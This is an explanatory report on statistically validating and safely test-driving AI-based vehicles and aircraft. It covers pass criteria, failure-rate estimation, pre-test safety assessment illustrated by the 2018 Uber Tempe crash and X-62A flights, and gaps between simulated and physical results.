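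The guarantee covers one type of attack with a fixed budget, on images from the same population as the calibration set. It does not cover a new attack, a larger budget or images from a different town. A guarantee for small changes spread over the whole image also does not cover a printed patch, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Successive frames from one drive do not count as independent images. The test can reject a safe model, since it limits only the chance of certifying an unsafe one.

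Another limitation is that the definition of risk doesn't count an attack as successful if the model already gets the image wrong. A detector that never recognises a pedestrian would therefore have an adversarial risk of zero. An assessor also needs the ordinary error rate, particularly because training a model to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on normal images, as the experiments confirmed.

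### Safety certificate or security approval?

Carmakers already have a separate standard for deliberate attacks, ISO/SAE 21434, and there are good reasons to keep security approval separate from safety approval too. A safety assessor has to estimate risk, which nobody can do for an attacker who has not yet appeared. Attacks also change faster than roads and weather, so a security finding may need revision within weeks. Finally, a public safety certificate with detailed test results could help the next attacker. Wang and colleagues kept such details confidential, agreeing with the manufacturers not to reveal which car had which weakness.

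The safety certificate should cover attacks because the pedestrian is in equal danger whether the cause is glare or a poster, and because the protections overlap. The shuttle's laser scanner guards against both. If accidental failures and attacks were reviewed separately, each review could approve a safeguard without noticing that it interferes with another, as the emergency brake did in the OpenPilot tests. Feng and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act requires assessments of certain systems to cover both accuracy and resilience to perturbations or unauthorised use.

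Safety and security assessors can reasonably divide the testing according to what an attacker needs to access. Anyone on a public road can put up a poster or make a hostile manoeuvre, and similar conditions can arise by accident, so the safety assessor should require tests of both on the whole vehicle. Assessing software intrusion requires different expertise and frequent updates, so it suits a separate security approval. The safety certificate should depend on that approval remaining valid, because an intruder who controls the brakes can defeat every protection the safety assessor examined. The certificate should also name the attacker models used in testing, with details of any unrepaired weakness in a confidential annex.

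## When has a system passed?

A shuttle that stops 1.9 m short of the dummy has met the test criterion for that run. Approval depends on the campaign criterion, which might be no failures in 299 randomly drawn cases.

As with the virtual test plan, the applicant and the assessor should agree on both rules before anyone sees a result. Suppose the shuttle completes 199 clean runs and then stops too close to the dummy on the 200th. If the rules are not yet fixed, the engineers could lower the required margin, decide that such strong glare lies outside the ODD, or end the campaign at run 199. Each might look sensible by itself, but the 199 clean runs would no longer be evidence of safety.

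ISO 21448 has a rule of this kind for road driving, described in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The tester sets the distance in advance at −ln(*α*)/*A*, where *A* is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and *α* is the acceptable chance of passing a vehicle whose rate is *A* or higher. The vehicle passes only if it covers the whole distance without behaving hazardously. With *α* = 0.05, the distance is about 3/*A*, which is the same formula as for accident-free driving.

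### How many clean runs are enough?

For separate runs, the calculation starts from the probability *p* that the shuttle fails a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

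| Claimed limit on the failure probability | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate from a given number of clean runs. Thirty clean runs on a track support only the claim that the shuttle fails less than about 9.5 per cent of the time. The ten runs planned for the low-sun case, if all are clean, would support a limit of 26 per cent for that case only.

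The 95 per cent describes how well the rule screens out bad systems. A shuttle that fails in 1 per cent of runs or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The probability that a shuttle that passes has a failure rate below 1 per cent also depends on what the assessor knew about it beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A shuttle that fails once in 1,000 runs has a tenth of the 1 per cent limit's failure rate, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. A rule that allows one failure in 473 runs screens out bad shuttles equally well, and the good one passes 92 per cent of the time. The applicant has to choose one rule at the start. Starting with the no-failure rule and switching to the other after a failure raises the chance of passing a shuttle that fails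 1 per cent of the time from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

### What the formula assumes

The runs have to be independent. If the 299 runs are 23 different cases, each repeated 13 times, and the shuttle always responds to a case in the same way, the repetitions add nothing. The 23 clean cases then support a limit of only about 12 per cent. Runs on the same morning, with the same dummy and the same patch of asphalt, are rarely this similar, but they are not fully independent.

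The cases also have to be representative, which means that each kind is drawn in proportion to how often it occurs in service. Engineers call this set of frequencies the operational profile. The ODD allows the shuttle to operate in low sun, and the profile gives how often it does so, say on one crossing in 50. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, argue that any estimate of reliability needs an explicit profile, because reliability depends on how people use the software.

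Mileage targets for whole fleets also assume that testing is representative and that crashes occur independently of one another. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, calculated that a self-driving fleet would need about 401 million miles without a fatal or serious crash to match the record of New York's taxis. They call even this figure optimistic because it depends on both assumptions.

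### Turning search results into a failure rate

Adversarial testing deliberately uses unrepresentative cases, so the share of runs that fail does not estimate the failure rate in service. Importance sampling can correct for this if the testers know each case's probability in service, *p*(*x*), and its probability in the search, *q*(*x*). The estimated failure probability is the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

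In an invented search of 1,000 runs, 800 take place in low sun, although only 2 per cent of real crossings do:

| Light | Share of real crossings | Runs | Failures | Weight per run | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 2% | 800 | 400 | 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025 | 10 |
| Other light | 98% | 200 | 1 | 0.98 / 0.2 = 4.9 | 4.9 |

The shuttle failed 40.1 per cent of the runs, but the weighted estimate is 14.9/1,000, or about 1.5 per cent.

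The estimate depends on the assumption that 2 per cent of crossings take place in low sun. If the true share is 10 per cent, the weights become 0.125 and 4.5, and the same runs give an estimate of 5.45 per cent. The company could not detect this mistake from the test results, so it has to measure the share separately, for example by counting crossings along the route.

The single failure in ordinary light accounts for a third of the original estimate. Without it, the estimate would have been 1 per cent, and with a second such failure it would have been almost 2 per cent. More runs in ordinary light would make the estimate more reliable, even though they would find few failures. The estimate also leaves out failures in any condition that the search never tries, however common that condition is.

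The shuttle's virtual search does not fit this method. Simulated annealing picks each case based on earlier results, so the probability of picking any particular case is hard to calculate. The simplest remedy is to draw a second set of virtual runs at random from the operational profile. The engineers can then use the search to find failures and the random set to estimate how often they occur.

### Bayesian safety validation

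A search can also be built from the start to support an estimate. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It was a prototype from Xwing, a company that was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method samples the conditions of the approach, in this case the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of descent, and leaves the individual pixels alone. It works in rounds:

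1. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how likely the detector is to fail at each combination of distance and angle, and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. The program picks three new combinations: one where the prediction is very uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one from inside the predicted failure region. It favours combinations that are common in service.
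3. A flight simulator produces an image for each, and the detector either finds the runway or misses it.
4. The program updates the model with the results and returns to step 2.

After 333 rounds, the detector had missed the runway in 571 of 999 images, or 57 per cent. The program does not use this share as its estimate. It takes the fitted model's prediction at each point of a fine grid, 250,000 points in all, and weights each point by how often it occurs in service:

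estimated failure probability = Σ *p*(*x*) *g*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is 1 if the model predicts a failure at *x* and 0 otherwise. The result was 0.58 per cent, about one-hundredth of the raw share. Random sampling from the same profile would have produced only about 6 failures in 999 images.

Another experiment shows why finding the most failures is the wrong goal when making an estimate. It tested several versions of the search, with 90 runs each, on an artificial problem with a known answer and two separate failure regions. A version that sampled only predicted failure regions found failures in 71 per cent of its runs, but its estimate was wrong by 22 per cent. The full method found failures in only 30 per cent of its runs, and its estimate was wrong by less than 4 per cent.

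Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, built the method into Xwing's certification framework. In an illustrative hazard analysis, they rated a missed runway as a major failure and allowed it on at most one in 10,000 approaches. The estimated rate of 0.58 per cent was 58 times that limit. They proposed that an applicant in this position could improve the network, or switch it on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit. They also recommended flying some of the test points to check the simulator.

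If an applicant picks the 2-mile limit because the detector did well there in the tests, the same tests cannot also confirm that limit, which should be checked in a new test campaign. The estimate also needs an upper bound before it is compared with a requirement. Moss and colleagues give a confidence interval formula for systems that respond partly by chance, but for a deterministic detector like this one, the method produces a single number without an interval.

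The 0.58 per cent figure is best read as an illustration. Both papers report it, but one describes 333 rounds and the other 33, and they make different assumptions about how often each distance and angle occurs. Either difference would normally change the result. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends largely on the operational profile, and they recommend learning it from flight data.

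In 2023 both papers described the method as a supplement to the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of Xwing's cargo aircraft. Research on road vehicles has since used related weighting. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the scenarios into cells, sets a minimum number of tests for each, and then adds tests to each cell in proportion to the square root of its risk weight. A cell with 100 times the weight of another gets 10 times as many added tests.

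### Does scenario-based testing have a statistical foundation?

Such methods are still unusual in the car industry, where testers commonly work through a catalogue of difficult scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers using this approach cannot yet determine when to stop, how much risk remains, whether the approach makes vehicles safer than ordinary driving tests would, or how simulator errors affect the results.

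Testers often stop when they have covered every scenario on a list, but coverage depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If the shuttle's engineers split walking speeds into five bands and test one speed in each, they have full coverage. They would also have full coverage with two bands and two tests, and they couldn't tell from either result how often the shuttle will hit somebody.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could spend months on a search that finds only such faults and hardly reduce accidents. Random driving, by contrast, tends to find the faults that people will encounter.

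In a simple model for comparing random and scenario-based testing, a vehicle has one fault, and the testers repair it perfectly if they find it. The fault causes a failure with probability *q* in a random case from service, so the expected remaining failure probability after *t* random tests is *q*(1 − *q*)^*t*. If each scenario-based test finds the fault with probability *d*, the result is *q*(1 − *d*)^*t*. Scenario-based testing is better only if *d* is greater than *q*.

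Whether scenario-based or random testing is more likely to miss a fault depends on how common the affected type of scenario is in real driving. Suppose there are 50 types of scenario, 1,000 tests are available, and a fault causes failures in 5 per cent of cases of one type only. A scenario-based campaign with 20 tests per type has a 36 per cent chance of missing the fault. Random testing has a 90 per cent chance of missing it if the affected type makes up 0.2 per cent of real driving, but less than a 1 per cent chance if the type makes up 10 per cent.

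*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* proposes a way to supply the missing statistics. For each scenario, it multiplies how often the scenario occurs by how likely a crash is and how severe the crash would be, then adds the results over the whole ODD to get the remaining risk. The frequencies would come from recordings of many kilometres of ordinary driving. Zhao and colleagues accept this kind of sum in principle but doubt that testers can estimate the frequencies well enough, particularly as new roads and roadworks keep changing them.

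*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* offers a stopping rule. Testing ends when the uncertainty in the success rate of every cell is small enough. To know a cell's rate to within *ε*, except with probability *δ*, the tester needs at least

*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

independent tests. For 5 percentage points either way and *δ* = 0.05, that is 738 tests per cell. This is a real statistical rule, but too coarse for rare failures, since a cell with a measured success rate of 99 per cent might truly be at 94. Narrowing the range to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million tests per cell. The tester also still has to decide where one cell ends and the next begins.

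The criticism therefore applies to any applicant who completes a catalogue of scenarios and then claims a low accident rate. It is weaker for a shuttle on a fixed route, because the operator can put a camera at each crossing for a few months and count how often people step out from behind vans. A company planning to sell cars across a continent cannot do this.

### Testing again after a repair

After a failed campaign, the engineers repair the shuttle and repeat the failed cases, but passing these shows little more than that the repair worked on them. Suppose the shuttle failed 3 of 299 random cases, and the team retrained the detector on images from those three. The detector may have learned to handle those images and little else. The shuttle would then pass all 299 cases, although its failure rate in service had hardly changed. To claim a rate below 1 per cent, the team needs the shuttle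 to pass 299 new random cases.

Zhao and colleagues assume in their model that a repair removes the whole fault and creates no new one. Retraining can break both assumptions, so a team that retrains its system cannot add failure-free runs from before the repair to those from after it.

Even with fresh cases, a pass is weaker evidence if the team has made repeated attempts. If ten successive versions of the shuttle all fail 1 per cent of the time, each has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 clean runs, and the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent. The applicant can prevent this by dividing the 5 per cent among the campaigns in advance, with 2.5 per cent for the first, 1.25 per cent for the second, and half as much for each one after that. The first campaign then needs 368 clean runs and the second 437.

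Durand and colleagues deal with the same problem by keeping the test data secret. A separate certification team holds the data, runs each new version of the network on it, and reports the results. The developers may learn what kind of failure occurred, for example that the network misses distant runways, but they do not get the failed images for retraining. This slows overfitting but does not prevent it, because the developers still learn something about the hidden data from each report. The 3,488 images in the certification set also came from only nine flights, so the set held far fewer than 3,488 independent tests.

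*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* criticises the habit of testing a whole vehicle, patching whatever fails and testing again. Koopman and Wagner want each test to correspond to a written requirement or design document. Engineers can then trace a failure to a wrong requirement, which a patch would only have hidden.

### Can testing prove a very low failure rate?

A more basic objection to campaign criteria is that testing can never show that a system is safe enough for the most critical uses. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this would require an impractical amount of testing. They also found that models that extrapolate from a falling failure rate could not avoid the problem.

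Under Xwing's hazard analysis, the detector may miss the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. The company's cargo airline operated a little over 400 flights a week. If every flight counted as an independent and representative approach, the airline could test that limit in about 75 weeks, with the detector running but not guiding the aircraft. A catastrophic failure, such as a wrong pitch angle, may occur at most once in a billion approaches, and testing that limit would take the same fleet over 140,000 years.

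According to Koopman (2017), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, safety standards require a careful development process, and testing then checks that the developers carried it out properly, without measuring the failure rate directly. On this view, a failure on the track is mainly evidence that something went wrong earlier, perhaps in the hazard analysis or the choice of training images. Passing by luck is also not enough. Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, want developers to build in points where they can observe what the system is doing, to tell whether it passed for the right reason.

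This is a good reason not to ask tests to prove one failure in a billion, but it doesn't justify giving up on measurement. Ashmore (2014) showed in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one realistic case, and warned that a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The runway detector is a similar case. Its limit is loose enough to test because other systems check its output, so a missed runway need not cause a crash.

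Evidence about the process also affects how confident an assessor can be after a set of clean runs. Suppose, to simplify, that a shuttle is either sound and never fails, or flawed and fails on 1 per cent of runs. Two applicants' shuttles each complete 299 clean runs. The assessor had already judged from the design and development records that the first shuttle was 90 per cent likely to be sound, and the runs raise this to 99.5 per cent. The second applicant's records justified only 10 per cent, and the same number of clean runs raises it to 69 per cent.

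An assessor who reasons this way has to justify the starting figure. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the partial knowledge that the evidence supports and then calculates the worst conclusion consistent with it. They consider it an open problem to find such prior knowledge for self-driving vehicles and turn it into a probability of failure.

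## What must be shown before physical testing begins?

Before the shuttle's first track run, somebody has to decide that the run is safe to attempt, even though nobody yet knows whether the shuttle itself is safe. The applicant therefore needs a separate, much narrower argument that covers only specific runs, on a specific track, with specific people nearby. The pre-test safety assessment is the review of that argument.

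### Assuming that the system will fail

The argument for approval depends mainly on the shuttle working. The argument for a test should hold even if the shuttle fails. Roughly, the chance that a run injures somebody is

P(injury) = P(system errs) × P(safeguards fail, given the error) × P(a person is in the way, given both).

For a first track run, the assessor can set the first factor to 1 and check whether the product is still small enough. A fence and a foam dummy bring the third factor close to zero, so the team can safely test a detector even if nobody trusts it. On a public street, the team cannot keep people away, so it needs good evidence about the detector before testing starts.

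Virtual results can help keep staff safe on the track, because they show how the shuttle fails. If the shuttle carries straight on in every simulated failure, staff are safer beside the lane than at the end of it. They also need a barrier, because the simulation may be inaccurate about this too.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) similarly describes a bounded test as having a boundary, monitoring, a means of intervention and a record of the remaining risk. In its example, a warehouse robot's real gripper handles a load inside a guarded work cell, and a safety relay trips if the contact exceeds the permitted limits, whatever the cause. The remaining risks include contact with a human and untested combinations of delays, and somebody has to accept them before the test.

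According to the Department of Defense, autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A test team therefore cannot rely on the person supervising the machine to handle every unresolved hazard, which is largely what Uber did in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system and an operator at the wheel who could take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object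 and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because a false alarm might otherwise cause a violent stop. The operator was supposed to act in that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

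The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators had contributed. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

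Besides imposing the one-second wait, the software limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that began braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, without the wait, would still have hit the woman at over 30 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. A pre-test assessment has to cover settings like these, even if engineers chose them for reasons that had little to do with safety.

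Uber knew that people might cross the road away from crosswalks. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. But Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Each decision about the car had a reason but left more to the operator. An assessor who considered each decision separately might have accepted them all, so assessors also have to ask what would protect a pedestrian if the operator looked away.

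### Learned flight control on the X-62A

The US Air Force uses the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, to test experimental flight controls. DARPA (2023), the US military's research agency, reported that learned controllers had flown it against simulated opponents with a safety pilot on board. There were no major problems, but the aircraft behaved differently in some ways from the simulations. The pilots could disengage the AI independently, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the later dogfights. The Air Force had previously prohibited machine learning in flight, partly because there was no such independent control.

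The aircraft also has automatic "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, and the Air Force kept them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. Engineers had first proved the trips in the late 1990s, so the new, unproven machine-learning software operated within a well-understood system. Teams run software-in-the-loop and then hardware-in-the-loop simulations before live flight, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

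*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) sets out the reasoning for a hypothetical test of this kind in more detail. A neural network flies the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, in daylight and clear weather, between a minimum and a maximum altitude. The safety pilot takes over if other traffic comes close. In early flights, the lead aircraft can be a simulator on the ground that sends its position to the aircraft the network is flying, so a mistake cannot cause a collision between the two.

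The network has three safeguards: a filter corrects its commands, the safety trips disconnect it if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions, and the pilot can take over at any time. The range is smaller than the aircraft could handle, so the pilot has room to recover after the network is disconnected, whereas Uber's design left its operator almost none.

The filter passes on the permitted command that is closest to the one the network wants:

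minimise ‖*u*_wanted − *u*‖², provided that *u* keeps the aircraft safe.

A safe command has to allow for the future, since an aircraft can be at a permitted distance from another and already be closing too fast to avoid it. The same method could stop the shuttle from hitting a fence. If the fence is *d* metres away, the room left after a full stop is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*.

At 25 km/h, with brakes that slow the shuttle at 4 m/s², *h* is already −1 m when the fence is 5 m away, so a collision is unavoidable. The filter therefore has to act earlier. It can require d*h*/d*t* + *kh* ≥ 0, which lets *h* shrink quickly when it is large but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. With *k* set to 1 per second, the filter starts to brake gently about 13 m from the fence and reaches full braking only if *h* falls to zero.

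*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a related filter flew on the X-62A in September 2024 and completed all 14 planned test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human was flying, so the tests examined the filter without relying on a learned controller. The results are encouraging, but the tests were few. Even if they counted as 14 independent runs, they would support only the claim that the filter fails less than about 19 per cent of the time.

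The comparison with Tempe is a little unfair, because a fighter at altitude has far more empty space around it than a car in a town. Road testers can make up for some of this by limiting the car's speed.

### Who permits the test

The documents required before a test vary widely:

| Test | What the applicant provides | Who permits it |
|---|---|---|
| US Army system used by soldiers | Safety assessment report with the hazards and remaining risks, if the contract requires one | The Army, through a safety release that states the hazards and operating limits |
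| Car with an operator, California (2019) | Permit application; trained operators; earlier tests in controlled conditions | Department of Motor Vehicles |
| Car with an operator, Arizona (2018) | No application | No specific approval |
| Civil experimental aircraft, United States | Description of the aircraft and the planned flights | Federal Aviation Administration, through an experimental certificate with limits |

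Under MIL-STD-882E, a contract can include a safety assessment report as a task. The standard also requires someone with authority to accept the remaining risk before a test exposes anyone to it, and higher risk ratings need more senior signatories. The Army's separate process for releasing equipment to soldiers also covers equipment for tests and demonstrations. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel writes that the current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI, and lists AI among the subjects for the standard's next edition. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves more detail on risk management and safety engineering to later releases. The military thus has a clear procedure for approving a test, but less guidance on what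 evidence about a learned component should justify approval.

American civil aviation rules have long confined an experimental aircraft to an assigned area until flights show that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. The Air Force approves flights of its own aircraft, including the X-62A.

The requirements for starting road trials vary much more by place. The French decree described earlier requires a preliminary safety case for a particular route. In the United States, the federal regulator has only invited developers to submit safety self-assessments. By late 2019 it had received 16, while 62 developers held test permits in California. The NTSB recommended making the self-assessments compulsory and having the regulator evaluate them. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, they are still voluntary and unevaluated, and many states don't require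 developers to meet any risk-management requirements before road tests. The Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped* lists a safety framework for automated driving among the rules the regulator was working on in July 2025.

Compulsory review is difficult partly because, as the NTSB acknowledged, there is no standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings. But a reviewer who assumes that perception will fail does not need one. The NTSB wanted Arizona to require a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators. Even a short application containing such a plan would have required Uber to explain why one operator was enough.

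### The shuttle's first track run

No single scheme prescribes the following assessment, which applies the same principles to the shuttle:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Open hazards | Missed pedestrian in low sun; brakes release too soon |
| Virtual results | All simulated failures stay in the lane |
| Untested functions | Braking force and emergency stop; a human driver measures both before the software takes control |
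| Staff and bystanders | Nobody inside the fence while the shuttle can move; control point beside the lane, behind a barrier |
| Speed and area | 5 km/h on a straight, dry, empty lane |
| Emergency stop | Cuts power and applies the brakes without using the driving software; also acts if the radio link fails |
| Supervisor | Watches the shuttle and has no other task |
| Abort if | Anybody enters the fenced area, the shuttle exceeds 6 km/h, or it strays 0.5 m from its path |
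| Remaining risk accepted by | A named director outside the test team |

The first run uses no dummy and carries no passengers. It is meant to show that the software can drive the shuttle in a straight line and that the supervisor can stop it. The director should know enough about the shuttle to question the engineers, but should not be responsible for keeping the tests on schedule.

The size of the safe area depends on how far the shuttle can travel after something goes wrong. Suppose the supervisor takes 1 second to react and the radio adds 0.5 seconds. Until the team has measured the brakes, it can assume 2 m/s², half the value in the safety plan. The distance is then 1.5*v* + *v*²/4. For a shuttle weighing 3 tonnes, this gives:

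| Stage | Top speed | Distance to stop | Energy a barrier must absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lane | 5 km/h | 2.6 m | 3 kJ |
| Moving dummy | 15 km/h | 10.6 m | 26 kJ |
| Moving dummy, full speed | 25 km/h | 22.5 m | 72 kJ |

The last column matters if the emergency stop fails. At full speed a barrier has to absorb 25 times as much energy as in the first run, so a fence that is strong enough for the first stage may be too weak for the third.

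The supervisor is a weaker safeguard on the street. Suppose the supervisor is an operator on board who has a brake pedal and waits to see whether the shuttle will brake for a pedestrian by itself. At 25 km/h, the detector should report her by the time she is 11 m away, and the shuttle should start braking half a second later, when she is 7.5 m away. If it doesn't, the operator has only 0.2 seconds before a collision becomes unavoidable, even with good brakes. At 15 km/h, the operator has 1.6 seconds. Braking earlier protects the pedestrian, but the team then doesn't learn whether the shuttle would have stopped. The team should therefore test late braking on the track, where the shuttle can hit a dummy, and begin its street trials at 15 km/h or less.

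### Widening and withdrawing authority

The shuttle moves to the next stage only after the team has compared the results with its predictions and the director has signed again. A new function can also be tested at first without any control over the vehicle. In a 2015 flight test described by Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic collision-avoidance system recorded when it would have intervened but did not act, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding a collision.

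The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. A second operator, or a camera that detects when the operator looks away, may therefore be more necessary after a thousand uneventful trips than after ten. Uber removed the second operator from its test cars when it wanted to put more cars on the road.

A failed run need not stop the tests. If the shuttle hits the dummy in low sun, as the simulator predicted, the run has confirmed the prediction without endangering anyone. The team should stop if something happens that contradicts the argument that the test is safe. For example, if the shuttle swerves towards the control point or the emergency stop takes half a second longer than before, the shuttle should stay parked even if no run has failed its test criterion. The team then keeps the recordings, finds the cause and returns to a stage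 whose safeguards do not depend on the mistaken assumption.

The safety argument for track testing still holds after the detector is retrained, provided the rest of the software is unchanged, because it already assumed that the detector would miss everyone. Permission for street trials relied on the old detector's results, so the director should withdraw it until the track tests have been repeated with the new detector.

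Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When the company resumed nine months later, in Pittsburgh, it had lowered its top speed from 45 to 25 mph and was using a 1-mile loop. Each car had two operators and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched on.

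## How often do simulated results match physical ones?

Nobody has a general figure for how often physical tests confirm simulated results. The rate depends on the simulator, the vehicle and the cases testers choose to repeat. In a 2020 experiment with a full-sized car, track results matched the simulation in 5 of the 8 runs where it predicted a failure and 14 of the 15 where it predicted a pass. These 23 runs covered only seven cases of one scenario.

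A single agreement percentage combines two kinds of mismatch that have different consequences. In a false alarm, a test fails in simulation but passes physically, and engineers may spend weeks repairing a fault that exists only in the simulator. False confidence, where a test passes in simulation but fails physically, is more serious because the fault stays in the vehicle.

### Six sources of the gap

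Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, divide a driving test into six components. A simulation can differ from reality in any of them, as these invented examples show for the shuttle:

| Component | Difference between simulation and reality | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The real road slopes downhill by 3 per cent; the simulated one is flat | The shuttle needs 0.5 m more to stop |
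| Other road users | A real pedestrian hesitates; the simulated one keeps walking | She is still in the path when the shuttle arrives |
| Sensors | Low sun causes glare in the real lens | The detector reports her at 10 m instead of 14 m |
| Localization | The shuttle's estimate of its position is 1 m behind the truth, so it starts slowing (at 1 m/s²) for a parking bay 1 m late | It passes the bay at 20.6 km/h instead of 20 and needs 0.3 m more to stop |
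| Vehicle dynamics | The real brakes slow the shuttle by 3.5 m/s² instead of 4 | It needs 0.9 m more to stop |
| Computer timing | The onboard processor takes 0.1 s longer | It needs 0.7 m more to stop |

Most of these differences change the verdict only if their effect on the shuttle's behavior exceeds its margin. Suppose the simulated detector reports the pedestrian at 14 m, which gives a score of +3.0 m at 25 km/h. The slope, the weaker brakes and the slower processor together add about 2.2 m to the stopping distance, so the shuttle still passes. If the detector reports her at 11.2 m, the score is only +0.2 m, and any one of the three would turn the pass into a failure. The hesitating pedestrian is an exception, because she can change the verdict even if the shuttle drives exactly as it did in simulation.

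Visual realism is a poor guide to whether simulated results match physical ones. Simulated asphalt in the wrong shade of grey doesn't matter if the detector still reports the pedestrian at the same distance, but an invisible delay may change the result of a borderline test.

Errors can also cancel each other. If the real brakes need 0.9 m more to stop than the simulated ones, but the simulated detector reports pedestrians 0.9 m later than the real one, the final gap is the same in both tests. Engineers who then improve the camera model will make the agreement worse. To notice the cancellation, they need to compare the detection distance and the start of braking as well as the final gap.

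Testers can look for the cause of a mismatch by replacing one simulated component at a time, for example by feeding recorded camera images to the detector. This works for detection but not for the whole drive, because once the shuttle brakes earlier or later than it did during the recording, the images no longer match its position.

### A full-sized car on a test track

For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) carried out the 23 track runs at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car was a Lincoln MKZ with a laser scanner, cameras and the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5. For the virtual tests, they used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed copy of part of the site in the LGSVL simulator.

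In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. Three parameters varied: how long she waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far she walked before stopping (4 to 7 m) and how long she hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. This rule is stricter at the side of the car than at the front, because the side is 0.95 m from the car's centre and the front bumper is 2.1 m from it.

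The team simulated 1,294 cases drawn at random from these ranges, and 2 per cent were unsafe. They plotted the results and picked seven cases for the track: two simulated failures, three passes close to failures on the plot, and two passes surrounded by other passes. They left out a group of failures with long starting delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
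|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.2 m | 4 | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 |
| Failure 2 | 1.9 m | 4 | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 |
| Marginal pass 1 | 4.1 m | 2 | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 |
| Marginal pass 2 | 4.8 m | 5 | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 |
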